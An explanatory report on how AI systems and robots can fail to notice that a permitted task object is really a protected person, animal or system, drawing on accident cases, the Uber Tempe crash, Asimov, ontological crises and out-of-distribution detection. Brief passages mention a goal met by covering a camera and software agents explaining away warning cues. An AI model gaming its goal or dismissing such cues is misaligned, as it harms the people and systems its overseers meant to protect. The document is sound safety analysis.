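# Detecting when an object an AI system may act on is really something protected

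## What it means for a task object to be a protected entity

AI systems and robots usually work under a general permission. A warehouse robot may move boxes, a weeding machine may cut weeds, a security-testing agent may attack the machines on a practice network, and a moderation system may remove posts that break a rule. Occasionally, an item that seems to fall under the permission is really a person, an animal, a live computer system or protected speech, and whoever gave the permission did not mean to include it. Roboticists, machine-learning researchers, content moderators and military lawyers all face the problem of noticing such items in time, but they mostly use different names for it.

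An accident in South Korea became a widely repeated example of a robot mistaking a person for an object, though what happened is less clear than the headlines suggested. On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot at a paprika sorting centre in Goseong county crushed a technician's face and chest against a conveyor belt, and he died in hospital. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots and was there to check the robot's sensor. Police first said, according to Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*, that the sensor had recognised the man as a box and the gripper had lifted him. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot*, an agency story, repeated this account, and the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the death under similar headlines.

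On 9 November the police retracted most of their earlier account. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the head of the local investigations department described the robot as a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets, with no advanced AI. A second officer, speaking anonymously, said that the sensors identify boxes and that security footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which probably activated it. He called it "clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box". A fault is also possible, since reported sensor problems had already delayed the inspection by two days, according to The Independent's *South Korea robot crushes man to death*. None of these accounts describes a camera with a trained model, so the accident is poor evidence about what learned vision systems do.

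A much simpler device can produce the same result. WorkSafe WA's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013), from the Western Australian safety regulator, describes the death of a machine operator at a fertiliser factory. He squeezed through a gap in the perimeter fence while the power was on and accidentally tripped a light sensor. The arm of the palletiser (a robot that stacks goods on pallets) then moved and trapped him against the steel rollers of the pickup station.

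### The terms, and what a permission covers

A *task object* is an item that the system's instructions permit it to act on. A *protected entity* is a person, animal, system or piece of content that the system must not affect, whatever its task. A task object has a *hidden identity* when it is a protected entity but the system does not represent it as one. The identity need only be hidden from the system. For example, anyone standing in the Goseong plant could have seen that there was a man at the conveyor.

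A system's instructions can permit it to act on a protected entity even though it must never affect one. This happens because people give permissions for descriptions ("boxes", "files older than a year", "hosts on the test network"), but the system acts on a particular thing, which may fit the description and also be protected.

Philosophers of action have long studied this gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* discusses Donald Davidson's example of a person who flips a switch, which turns on the light, which alerts a burglar. On Davidson's view, this is a single action with three descriptions, and it is intentional under the first two but not the third. Smith (2012), a philosopher answering a reader's question, uses the example of Oedipus, who meant to kill the insolent stranger in his way but not to kill his father, although the stranger was his father.

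Permissions behave like intentions in this respect. Suppose an operator permits a robot to lift the next item on the belt, believing it to be a box, and the item is a man. If the robot lifts the item, it lifts a man, but it does not follow that the operator permitted it to lift a man, because a permission is tied to the description under which it was given. As a result, checking the action against the wording of the instruction will not reveal the error. A log entry that reads "lifted box" matches the instruction "lift the boxes" even when the robot has lifted a man.

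### Five ways an identity is hidden

The clearest case is the *misidentified* entity, where the system applies the permitted description to something that does not fit it. Goseong would be an example if the first police account had been correct. Other examples are a household robot whose model classifies a baby as a doll, and a software agent that mistakes a company's live server for part of a simulated exercise.

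A protected entity can also be *contained* in the object, as when a refuse lorry lifts a bin in which somebody is asleep. A better bin detector would only make the system more confident, because the object really is a bin. Other evidence, such as a weight reading, a thermal camera image or a look under the lid, could help the system detect the person.

In the second police account of what happened at Goseong, the protected entity is *attached* to the object. If the officer was right, the sensor responded to a real box that a man was holding. Here too, the permitted description is true but incomplete.

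An entity may have *changed in status* since it was labelled. On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, attributed the strike to a military "targeting error" and reported at least 175 deaths. US press reports from September, relayed by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), trace the error to an old label. The site had been recorded as a military facility years earlier, but satellite pictures from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. On this account the label was once correct, so it would have passed any check made on the day it was entered.

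Finally, somebody may have *deliberately disguised* the entity. DARPA, the American defence research agency, spent six days training a system to detect people, using a team of Marines who then tried to reach it undetected. Business Insider, citing Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*, reports that two Marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and another walked behind branches from a fir tree. Hauptman (2023), in *Marines Outwitted an AI Security Camera by Hiding in a Cardboard Box*, concluded that the way to get past a human detector is to not look human. The book is from early 2023, so the story illustrates the category but is weak evidence about current detectors. Disguise differs from the other four categories because somebody is working against the detector and can adapt when it improves.

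The categories overlap (a Marine under a box is both contained and disguised), and sorting every case into exactly one matters little. They are useful mainly because they call for different fixes. More training data may correct a misidentification, but it won't help with a label that was accurate and has since gone out of date unless the system also receives newer information.

### Three problems that look similar

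Some instructions are openly harmful, such as "crush that man" or "delete the hospital's records". They mention the protected entity, so a system can detect the danger by screening its instructions. When the entity's identity is hidden, the instruction appears harmless and may come from an honest operator. The system then has to find evidence of the danger in the object, its surroundings, or records about it.

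Damage to a bystander is harder to separate. The Korean news article *작업자 남았는데 로봇 재가동…40대 노동자 사망* (설, 2026) describes another death of this general sort, in Goseong county in September 2026. Staff at a food factory were testing a pallet-loading machine when it developed a fault. They stopped it, dealt with the fault and told the workers to leave, then restarted it without noticing that one man was still inside, tidying the goods on the pallet. The machine crushed his upper body, and he died four days later. Nothing in the report suggests that any sensor misidentified him as goods, though he was next to them when the machine moved.

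The difference matters because the standard way to protect bystanders is to keep them out, or to stop the machine when anything enters the space around it, whatever it is. This cannot work for task objects because they are supposed to be there, and a robot that stopped for everything on its conveyor could not do its job. Once a protected entity is in the place of a task object, or is holding one, something has to tell the two apart. The 2023 death is a borderline case that could reasonably be called a bystander accident.

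Accident statistics do not show how common each kind is. The South Korean figures that Asia Business Daily cites, for 2011 to 2020, list 355 casualties from industrial robots, including 29 deaths. They classify the casualties by mechanism, with 187 people caught or pinched and 121 in collisions, but do not record whether the machine was handling the person as a workpiece. Barriers also tend to be weakest when someone has a reason to be inside them. The Independent cites an American study that counted at least 41 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2017 and found that many of the robot strikes happened during maintenance.

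The remaining neighbour is a system that recognises the entity and acts on it anyway. The result can look the same from outside, but a rough test is whether the system would stop if it received the correct label. If it would, the fault lay in what it represented. If not, the fault is in its goals or in how its parts connect, and better detection will not fix it. The test hardly applies to the Goseong robot, which, as far as the reports go, had no category for people. The second officer probably meant this when he denied any confusion, since a machine can confuse a man with a box only if it has some representation of both.

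### Classifiers and their errors

Systems that do have such a category usually rely on a *classifier*, a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. Most classifiers first produce a score, such as 0.3 for "person", and the designer picks a *threshold* above which the system treats the item as protected. Four outcomes are possible, depending on whether the item is protected and whether the system treats it as protected.

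| | The item is a protected entity | The item is an ordinary task object |
|---|---|---|
| **The classifier flags it** | Hit: the system has grounds to stop | False alarm: work stops for nothing |
| **The classifier does not flag it** | Miss: the system acts on a protected entity | Correct pass: work goes on |

A *miss* (false negative) is a protected entity that the system treats as an ordinary task object, and a *false alarm* (false positive) is an ordinary task object that the system treats as protected. *Recall* is the share of protected entities that the detector recognises, calculated as hits divided by the sum of hits and misses.

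Recall matters more here than overall accuracy, as an invented example shows. Suppose a depot handles 100,000 items, and 10 of them are people or have people inside. A detector that never flags anything is right 99.99% of the time but has a recall of zero. Another detector flags 8 of the 10 and also 100 ordinary boxes, so its recall is 80% and about one alarm in 13 is genuine. With a lower threshold, it might flag 9 of the 10 and 2,000 ordinary boxes, so its recall would be 90% and about one alarm in 223 would be genuine. The lower threshold finds one more person but causes 1,900 more needless stops. Most people would accept that for a human life, but the staff who check each stop may get into the habit of clearing items without looking.

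Changing the threshold doesn't help a system that has no class for the protected entity. For example, a sensor that can only report "box" or "no box" cannot report a man at any threshold.

### Three steps that must all succeed

Even a good classifier can't identify a protected object if the evidence never reaches the system. At Minab, according to the reports that 凤凰网 relayed, American analysts noticed the change of use in 2019 but recorded it in a system that wasn't connected to the main military intelligence database. Some staff at US Central Command expected Maven, their AI-enabled targeting platform, to flag outdated or inconsistent entries. Palantir, which makes Maven, responded that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding gaps in the intelligence. Factory robots have a similar problem, because a sensor built to find boxes collects almost no information about the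 person carrying one. After Goseong, Christopher Atkeson, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the press that robots have limited sensing and therefore limited awareness of their surroundings.

Next, the system has to interpret the evidence correctly. The system in the DARPA test failed at this step, at least for the Marines under the box, since a cardboard box crossing open ground was in plain view and should have looked odd.

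Detecting a protected entity must also change what the system does. A robot's camera model might log "person" with high confidence while a separate box detector controls the arm. Strictly speaking, the person's identity is no longer hidden, since part of the system represents it, but he is no safer.

The steps happen in sequence, so their success rates multiply. If the evidence reaches the system in 90% of cases, the system reads it correctly in 90% of those, and the reading stops the action in 90% of those, the system spares the protected entity about 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the evidence arrives only half the time, even a perfect classifier leaves half of the protected entities exposed. Recall on labelled test images normally measures only the middle step, because someone has already made sure the person is in the picture, and the test doesn't involve stopping a robot arm.

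## Errors in the categories a system uses

A *category error* occurs when a system's categories leave out a protected entity or draw its boundary wrongly. Measuring a detector's recall may not reveal these errors, because people usually label the test items with the same categories the detector uses. A detector with the wrong categories can therefore score perfectly and still miss people.

A system has made a category error, rather than an ordinary misperception, if it would act on a protected item even if it had complete and accurate information about it. If that information would lead it to treat the item as protected, the original mistake was in its perception.

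Category errors take three forms. With a *missing category*, the system has no category that both covers the protected entity and affects what the system does. With a *misdrawn boundary*, the system has a category for such entities, but its criterion excludes some of them. With a *model shift*, the criterion used to pick out the right things, but the system has since changed how it describes the world, and the criterion now picks out nothing or the wrong things.

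### A missing category: the Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. She was a bystander in the car's path, not a task object in the strict sense, because the car had no permission to act on anything in the road. The software is long out of date, but the crash remains useful as history because the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent US agency, investigated it. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software labelled her in her last seconds.

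The software could label an object a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. It used the label to forecast where the object would go. For a vehicle in a travel lane, it normally assumed a goal of moving along that lane and combined this with the vehicle's earlier positions. It assigned no goal to an "other" object, so it treated the object as stationary. It also assigned no goal to pedestrians unless they were near a crosswalk. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions.

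| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
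| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

Calculating an object's speed requires at least two positions, so an object without a history looks stationary. The woman was crossing the road throughout, but nearly every time her label changed, the software discarded her history and treated her as stationary again. When a label lasted long enough for her to build up a new history, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or cyclist would.

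By the time the software determined that she was fully in the car's path, avoiding her would have required harder braking than the software was designed to allow. Uber had also programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking because it worried about false alarms. After the pause, the car sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown, but it hit her at about 39 mph.

The software had a category for pedestrians but made no provision for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. The NTSB was not entirely consistent about how this mattered. In one passage, it wrote that the system never classified the woman as a pedestrian because there was no crosswalk. Elsewhere, it treated the wrong labels and the missing provision as separate failures, and noted that the software might have predicted a midblock crossing from a pedestrian's observed speed if it had kept the label "pedestrian"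 throughout. The second account fits the description of the design better, and it means that both the perception and the categories failed.

People at Uber knew about jaywalkers, the missing category, but nobody had put that knowledge into the software's predictions. The company's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing midblock, and their training covered jaywalkers.

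The NTSB named the human operator, rather than any of this, as the probable cause of the crash. She had been streaming a video on her phone, and investigators estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start responding.

Uber later changed the software so that it could predict a midblock crossing, kept an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and no longer paused before braking. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 version classified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. But Uber had changed several things at once and was replaying a case it already knew, so we can't tell from the simulation how much the new category contributed. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which Uber had switched off to avoid radar interference, might have prevented the crash. Volvo simulated 20 variations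 of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors, and its system avoided her in 17 of them.

Research on driving has since turned towards systems that can detect an object without naming it. In *occupancy prediction*, the software divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts which are filled. *O3N* (2026), a system of this type, groups the voxels of all unfamiliar classes into a single "unknown" class during training, so it can still record where an object is when it has no name for it. It also matches voxels to text, which lets it name things outside its labelled classes. *LOC* (2025) points out that training sets cannot cover every category, and that models with a fixed list are often overconfident about things not on it. It concludes that detecting unknown classes is more critical for a self-driving car than detailed labelling.

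If a system has a class for unknown objects, the part that plans the car's movements must also treat those objects with caution. Uber's software had such a class, but it did not protect the woman because the software assumed that objects classed as "other" were stationary.

In November 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles after they had entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the cars from its freeways only days earlier (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*). The US road-safety regulator was also investigating whether a 2025 software recall had stopped Waymo's cars from passing school buses with their stop signs out (Chen, 2026, *NHTSA investigates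 if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*). These failures may not be category errors, because a car could recognise a police officer and still have a poor rule for responding to a raised hand.

### A misdrawn boundary: Asimov's robots

The best-known treatment of misdrawn boundaries is in Isaac Asimov's science fiction, where the First Law of Robotics forbids a robot to injure a human being. In his 1957 novel *The Naked Sun*, the detective Elijah Baley objects that people misquote the law, which really forbids a robot to do anything that, "to its knowledge", will harm a human. A murderer could therefore order a robot to add poison to a person's food without telling it what the substance was, or split the job between several robots so that none of them knew enough to recognise the crime.

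Baley also imagines a warship controlled by a robot brain, with no crew or life support. Such a ship could naturally assume that all other ships were empty too, and destroy them with everyone on board. This is a case of contained entities, like the person asleep in a bin.

The robots in Baley's examples have a sound concept of a human being but lack facts, and a robot that learned about the poison would stop. In *Robots and Empire* (1985), Asimov removed this safeguard by changing the concept. The people of the planet Solaria have taught their robots that only someone with a Solarian accent is human. Such a robot could know everything about a foreign visitor, including her species, and still attack her without breaking the First Law as it understands it. The lower-ranking robots rely on their overseer to tell them who is human.

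Clarke (1993), in *Asimov's Laws of Robotics*, read the stories as a thought experiment about design. He pointed out that a designer could define "human" by skin colour, height or accent, and so manipulate what a robot does. The robots in the novel reach the same conclusion, that the Laws may be "whatever those who design robots define them to be". They settle on their own definition, which covers every member of *Homo sapiens*.

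The accent test resembles a common engineering shortcut, though fiction isn't evidence of how often real systems go wrong. Accent is easier to check than humanity, and the test would have worked well as long as everyone on the planet was Solarian. A company that trained a person detector only on pictures of standing adults might end up with a similarly narrow rule that no one wrote down or wanted.

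Testing might not expose the problem. If Solarians labelled the test set, their robots could find every "human" in it and score 100% recall. The testers would need labels from somebody who draws the boundary differently to reveal the error.

A protected category can also be too wide, which causes false alarms. Clarke mentions a scene in which an ordinary robot reacts more slowly because a humanlike robot confuses it. He also noticed that the Laws leave out a category, since they do not mention animals. He warned that either kind of mistake may be hard to correct later because a machine's values will mostly be implicit and scattered across the system rather than held in one replaceable part.

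### A model shift: de Blanc's ontological crises

A category that fits when it is defined can fail later because the system has adopted a new model of the world. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), de Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*. He uses *ontology* to mean an agent's model of its environment. The agent's goal is a *utility function*, which assigns a number to each state in that model. If the agent replaces the model, the numbers belong to states that the new model doesn't contain. In one of his examples, an agent has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its programmers have defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent then switches to a quantum model that contains no atoms as such, its goal is no longer well defined.

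De Blanc rejected defining the goal by the agent's sensor readings, even though they stay the same when the model changes, because they only stand in for what we care about. For example, a robot told never to crush anything that looked like a person on camera could comply by covering the camera.

He proposed to translate the goal instead. Call the old utility function *U*, and let φ be a map that takes each state of the new model to states of the old one, with a probability for each. The value of a new state *s* is then the average of the old values, weighted by those probabilities:

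value(*s*) = sum over old states *t* of φ(*t* | *s*) × *U*(*t*)

The difficulty is choosing φ. De Blanc looked for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that would let either model be used in place of the other. Translating a state of the new model into the old one, predicting an action's effect there, and translating the prediction back should give a result close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict the same sensor readings. He measured the mismatch with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how badly one probability distribution approximates another, and had a program search for the translations with the smallest total divergence.

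He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The table shows the map the program found and the value of each new position for this goal. The last column adds an invented variation, in which the old goal was only to stay out of position 3, with a penalty of −1 for being there.

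| New position | Old position it maps to | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if old position 3 is forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 | −0.496 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | −1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The agent should still go to the right end of the longer corridor, as most people would expect from the original goal. But only half of the prohibition carries over to the new middle position. An agent that maximises utility would therefore enter that position for any reward above 0.496, whereas before it would have entered the forbidden place only for a reward above 1. Better sensors would not help, because the agent may already be quite certain that it is in new position 3 and still be unsure how the old rule applies there.

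The method also doesn't take into account why somebody forbade position 3. The program picks φ by how well the two models predict each other, without using the utility function. If somebody forbade the position because a person was standing there, the translated penalty would protect that person only by luck.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is too slow for large ones. Even in the corridor example, the search reached different solutions on different runs, and the published map is the best of ten.

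### The ontology identification problem

A broader version of the problem is how to give a system a goal about something in the outside world when nobody knows what terms the system will use to describe that world. *Ontology identification problem*, an entry in Arbital, an online encyclopedia that covers AI alignment, introduces this problem with an imaginary machine that has unlimited computing power and a single goal, to make as much diamond as possible. The example uses diamond because it is easy to define precisely. The entry *diamond maximizer* defines the amount of diamond as the number of carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms.

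Even so, the programmers may not know what diamond is ultimately made of (*unknown substrate*), or they may know but be unable to find it in the machine's internal model (*unknown representation*).

Arbital illustrates the first difficulty with programmers who know about atoms but not about nuclei. Their machine's model treats carbon as a basic kind of object with the code number 6, and the machine identifies diamond by counting the 6s joined to exactly four other 6s. It then encounters evidence for quantum physics. If it can only consider worlds made of basic atoms, its simplest explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself made of atoms, is simulating quantum physics and feeding it the results. It will therefore try to make diamonds in the supposed world outside the simulation and disregard ours. A more sensible machine would conclude that carbon had been a nucleus with six protons all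 along, and would carry on making diamonds here. Arbital calls this step *utility rebinding* and describes it as an open problem for which nobody had proposed a formula.

Unknown representation is closer to the situation today's engineers face, and it doesn't require new physics. According to Arbital, the trouble will probably start much earlier, when a system merely finds a more efficient way to represent the same things. For example, a warehouse robot might have the rule "never grip an object of type PERSON". Its owner then replaces the vision software with a newer product that reports filled voxels and text descriptions and has no type called PERSON. The rule still loads but never triggers. A careful engineer would probably catch this, because the missing type has a name to search for. But the categories inside a neural network are unnamed patterns of numbers that retraining can change,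 so a rule that depends on one could stop working without any visible sign.

Rebinding can also force a moral decision. Once people describe persons by their parts, such as brain regions and abilities, they have to decide whether a chimpanzee, which has some of these parts, counts as a person. Arbital compares this to a diamond-making machine that has just learned about neutrons and must decide whether carbon-14 counts as carbon. The definition in *diamond maximizer* answers that question by allowing a carbon nucleus any number of neutrons, but its author could only think to include that clause because they already knew about isotopes.

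### Whether better perception can fix a category error

All this suggests that a system with a category error needs something other than sharper senses. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Better perception makes a system more accurate at deciding which of its own categories an item belongs to.
2. The system holds back only if it puts the item in a category that its rules protect.
3. In a category error, the protected entity does not belong to any such category by the system's own criteria.
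4. Therefore, the system will act on the protected entity however good its perception becomes.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the Solarian robots satisfy all of them. Better hearing would only make the robots more reliable at picking out foreigners. Real systems don't always satisfy every premise. Premise 2 fails for a system that also stops when an item matches none of its categories well, which is the idea behind anomaly detection. Premise 3 is only partly true of the Tempe crash, because the software had a pedestrian class and steadier labelling might have let it predict the woman's path.

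Premise 3 is also hard to check when a system has learned its categories from examples. Nobody wrote down a criterion for "person", so if the system misses a man curled up on the floor, engineers may not be able to tell whether it saw him poorly or learned a concept that leaves out people on the floor. More training pictures could fix either problem, so the distinction may not matter much to the engineers.

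The most serious challenge is to premise 1, which treats the list of categories as fixed. Large models learn their categories from enormous amounts of human writing and pictures, so they already have rich concepts of people, animals and much else. Before such models existed, a commenter on Arbital similarly argued that whatever process taught a machine what a programmer is could teach it again under a new theory of physics. The commenter thought that specifying the world by hand was an obvious dead end and that the puzzle was largely an artefact of the diamond example, but granted that getting agents to care about things in the outside world is a real problem.

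For missing categories, this reply seems largely right. A model that has read about stowaways, sleepwalkers and children playing hide-and-seek does not need an engineer to add "person inside a box" to a list. But a model with a large vocabulary may still fail to notice unfamiliar objects. *LOC* criticises earlier work on driving for relying on ever larger sets of categories, which teaches models how known classes relate instead of how to spot unknown objects. Having the right concept is also not enough if the rule that stops the robot's arm depends on something else, as the warehouse example shows.

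The reply is weaker for boundaries. A model that learns from people also learns their disagreements, and it can't learn the agreed status of a chimpanzee if people haven't agreed on one. A discussion on the Alignment Forum, *implications of automated ontology identification*, raises a related puzzle. If a procedure could find the right category inside a model from a limited set of human answers to purely factual questions, and finding it required an understanding of human values, then the information about values would have to come from somewhere other than the answers. One participant suggested that it came from assuming that there is a true boundary to find. That assumption is reasonable for diamonds, but people disagree about whether it holds for persons. Some researchers have therefore proposed *nonperson predicates*, tests that can certify only that something is not a person.

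Many entities are protected because of their role rather than their intrinsic properties. A company's live server, for example, is protected because customers depend on it, though its files can be identical to those on the test copy. Even a system with accurate concepts of live and test servers would have to check which one it was connected to.

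## Signs that an object is not what it was labelled

Even with all the right categories, a system needs evidence about the particular item in front of it. An *anomaly cue* is an observation that is less likely if the item is an ordinary task object than if it is something else. A cough coming from a box is a strong cue. Most cues are weaker, and no single cue would reveal every protected entity.

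### Where cues come from

The examples in this table are invented, apart from the school, which is the Minab case.

| Source of the cue | A protected entity it would reveal | One it would not reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | A child whose foot sticks out of a pile of laundry | A man inside a closed box |
| Heat | A fawn in a cool meadow at dawn | A tortoise at the same temperature as the soil |
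| Movement | A cat shifting about in a sack | A person asleep in a bin |
| Weight and resistance | An adult in a bin that should be empty | A kitten in a bin full of rubbish |
| Response to touch or a query | A sleeper who shouts when someone knocks | An unconscious person |
| Records of origin | A server whose address belongs to an outside company | A school that a database still lists as a military site |
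| A task that fails to go as expected | A live database that resists deletion because customers are using it | A live database that deletes without an error |

Mowing machines kill animals that hide in tall grass, so researchers have tested in the field whether thermal cameras can detect them. *Automatic Detection of Animals in Mowing Operations Using Thermal Cameras* reports a detection rate of nearly 100%, even at close to real mowing speeds. The cameras and people who inspected the images both did badly with a chicken in the densest grass. The grass probably blocked its heat, and its feathers kept much of it in.

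Heat cues also depend on the time of day and the distance. According to *Spatial scaling in bed-site selection by roe deer fawns*, a study of more than 600 fawn bed sites, the temperature difference between fawn and meadow is greatest in the early morning and shrinks as the sun warms the ground. In *No Effect of a Commercially Used Odor Repellent for Roe Deer*, a drone searched from 40 metres up, where a fawn covers only about 3.5 by 3.5 thermal pixels. From 50 metres, the same fawn would fall below the usual recommended minimum of 3 by 3.

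A system has to do something to get a response, such as knock, call out or send a query. This fails with entities that can't respond or are hiding. A young fawn, for example, lies still when it senses danger. *Use of aerial thermography to reduce mortality of roe deer fawns* describes an older method that works on the mother instead, so nobody has to find the fawn first. Researchers put up black plastic sacks on two-metre poles to scare the mothers. Of 22 fawns bedded near the sacks, mothers moved 18 on the same day and three more on the next.

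Software and online content have no body heat or weight, so records and unexpected failures matter more in identifying them. Records can be out of date, as they were at Minab. A failed task is a late cue, because the system has already started to act, and the failure usually has an ordinary cause such as a jam or a missing password. Some software agents have noticed such cues and explained them away.

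Several cues can also fail at once for the same reason. An unconscious person in a closed box can't be detected by appearance, movement or response, so a system that checks all three is hardly safer than a system that checks one. Adding a scale would help more, because it can register the person's weight even when the box is closed.

### How much a cue tells

The strength of a cue is its *likelihood ratio*:

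likelihood ratio = P(cue | protected entity) ÷ P(cue | ordinary task object)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that at dawn a thermal camera shows a warm patch for 90% of fawns and for 2% of fawn-sized areas of empty meadow. A warm patch is then 45 times as likely for a fawn as for an empty area. By noon, sunlit stones and bare soil might raise the 2% to 60%. The camera would still show a warm patch for 90% of fawns, but the ratio would fall to 1.5, so a warm patch would be only weak evidence of a fawn.

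The ratio multiplies the odds that the item is protected. If protected entities are rare, even a large ratio can leave the odds low. Suppose one item in 100,000 is protected, and a detector catches 99% of these and gives false alarms on 1% of the rest. Among 10 million items:

- 100 are protected, and the detector flags 99 of them.
- 9,999,900 are ordinary, and the detector flags 99,999 of them.

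Only 99 of the 100,098 alarms are genuine, so the chance that a given alarm is genuine is about 1 in 1,000. The likelihood ratio, 99 ÷ 1 = 99, gives the same answer, raising the odds from 1 in 100,000 to roughly 1 in 1,000. The detector is very good by most standards, but its alarms are still nearly always false. Whether a 1-in-1,000 chance is enough to stop for depends on what would be lost by stopping and by being wrong.

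If a second detector has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, alarms from both raise the chance that the object is something protected to about 9%. An alarm from a third such detector raises it to about 91%. Two thermal cameras looking at the same patch of grass would raise it much less, because whatever causes an error in one is likely to cause the same error in the other.

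The lack of a flag is also evidence. If the detector in the example doesn't flag an item, the chance that the item is protected falls to about 1 in 10 million. But the 99% detection rate is an average over all protected entities. If the detector catches only 10% of animals in dense grass, still with 1% false alarms, the lack of a flag there lowers the odds that an item is protected by less than a tenth.

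### How out-of-distribution detectors work

Calculating a likelihood ratio requires knowing how often protected entities produce the cue, and engineers may have few or no examples of them. *Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection* tries to manage without. It flags inputs unlike those a model was trained on, which this section calls *foreign* inputs. The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Engineers train a model on ordinary data, or take an existing one.
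2. They choose a *score*, a formula that turns the model's response to an input into a single number. A higher number means that the input looks more familiar.
3. They calibrate the detector by running it on ordinary items that they kept out of the training data and recording the scores.
4. They set a threshold that a chosen share of these items, usually 95%, scores above.
5. In use, the system flags every input that scores below the threshold.

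None of these steps needs a foreign example, so the engineers know the false-alarm rate in advance (5% here, as long as the ordinary items don't change) but not the recall.

Most scores come from a classifier. The simplest is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class, on the theory that it will be unsure about something new. Other scores use the *features*, the internal numbers from which the classifier calculates its answer. A common one is the Mahalanobis distance from an input's features *z* to the centre μ of the nearest class:

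distance² = (*z* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*z* − μ)

Here Σ describes how much the features of ordinary items vary in each direction, so a deviation counts for more where ordinary items vary little. A larger distance means a less familiar input, so the detector uses the negative distance as the score. Hybrid scores combine features with class probabilities.

Another approach uses a vision-language model, which matches pictures to text. Engineers give the model the names of the ordinary classes and a long list of names of other things. The score is the share of the picture's total similarity to all the names that comes from the ordinary ones.

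*Generative models*, which learn to produce data like their training data, offer two more scores. One is the probability the model assigns to an input. The other is *reconstruction error*, which is how much the original input differs from the model's attempt to restore it from a damaged copy.

Researchers usually report one of two measures. The *AUROC* is the probability that a random ordinary item is scored as more familiar than a random foreign one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The other is the share of foreign items that pass when 95% of ordinary items pass. Researchers call this a false-positive rate because they treat "familiar" as the positive answer, but in this report these items are misses.

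The 95% threshold also limits how strongly an alarm can indicate a protected item. With false alarms on 5% of ordinary items, the likelihood ratio can't exceed 20, even with perfect recall. If one item in 100,000 is protected, the chance that a flagged item is protected is at most 1 in 5,000.

### Unusual items and protected items

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) argues that the standard scores measure the wrong thing, and that larger models or cleverer formulas won't fully fix this. In its experiments, the scores flag some familiar inputs as unfamiliar and miss some unfamiliar ones.

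Most unusual items are harmless. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images, contain several objects, which makes a classifier's choice of label uncertain. These photographs are ordinary members of the collection, but uncertainty scores separated them from images from outside it with an AUROC of only about 0.6. An AI system in a depot would have the same trouble with wet boxes, torn labels and new packaging.

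An object from an unfamiliar class can also look typical. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training did not require the classifier to learn what distinguishes a dog from a cat, so its features for the two overlapped.

The mismatch is worse for protected entities. A photograph of a closed box looks ordinary even if a man is inside. A person in plain view may not be out-of-distribution (OOD) either, since training data from the web includes pictures of millions of people. Even a perfect OOD detector would only show whether an input differs from the training data, not whether the item is protected.

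Li and colleagues point out that the chance that an input is foreign depends on the ratio P(input | foreign) ÷ P(input | ordinary). A model trained only on ordinary data estimates only the denominator. Suppose one ordinary box in 10,000 has a misprinted logo, and one in 10,000 has holes punched outwards from the inside. A model trained only on ordinary boxes would score both as equally strange. The holes are a much stronger cue because a trapped animal or person might make them, but that affects the numerator, which the model doesn't estimate.

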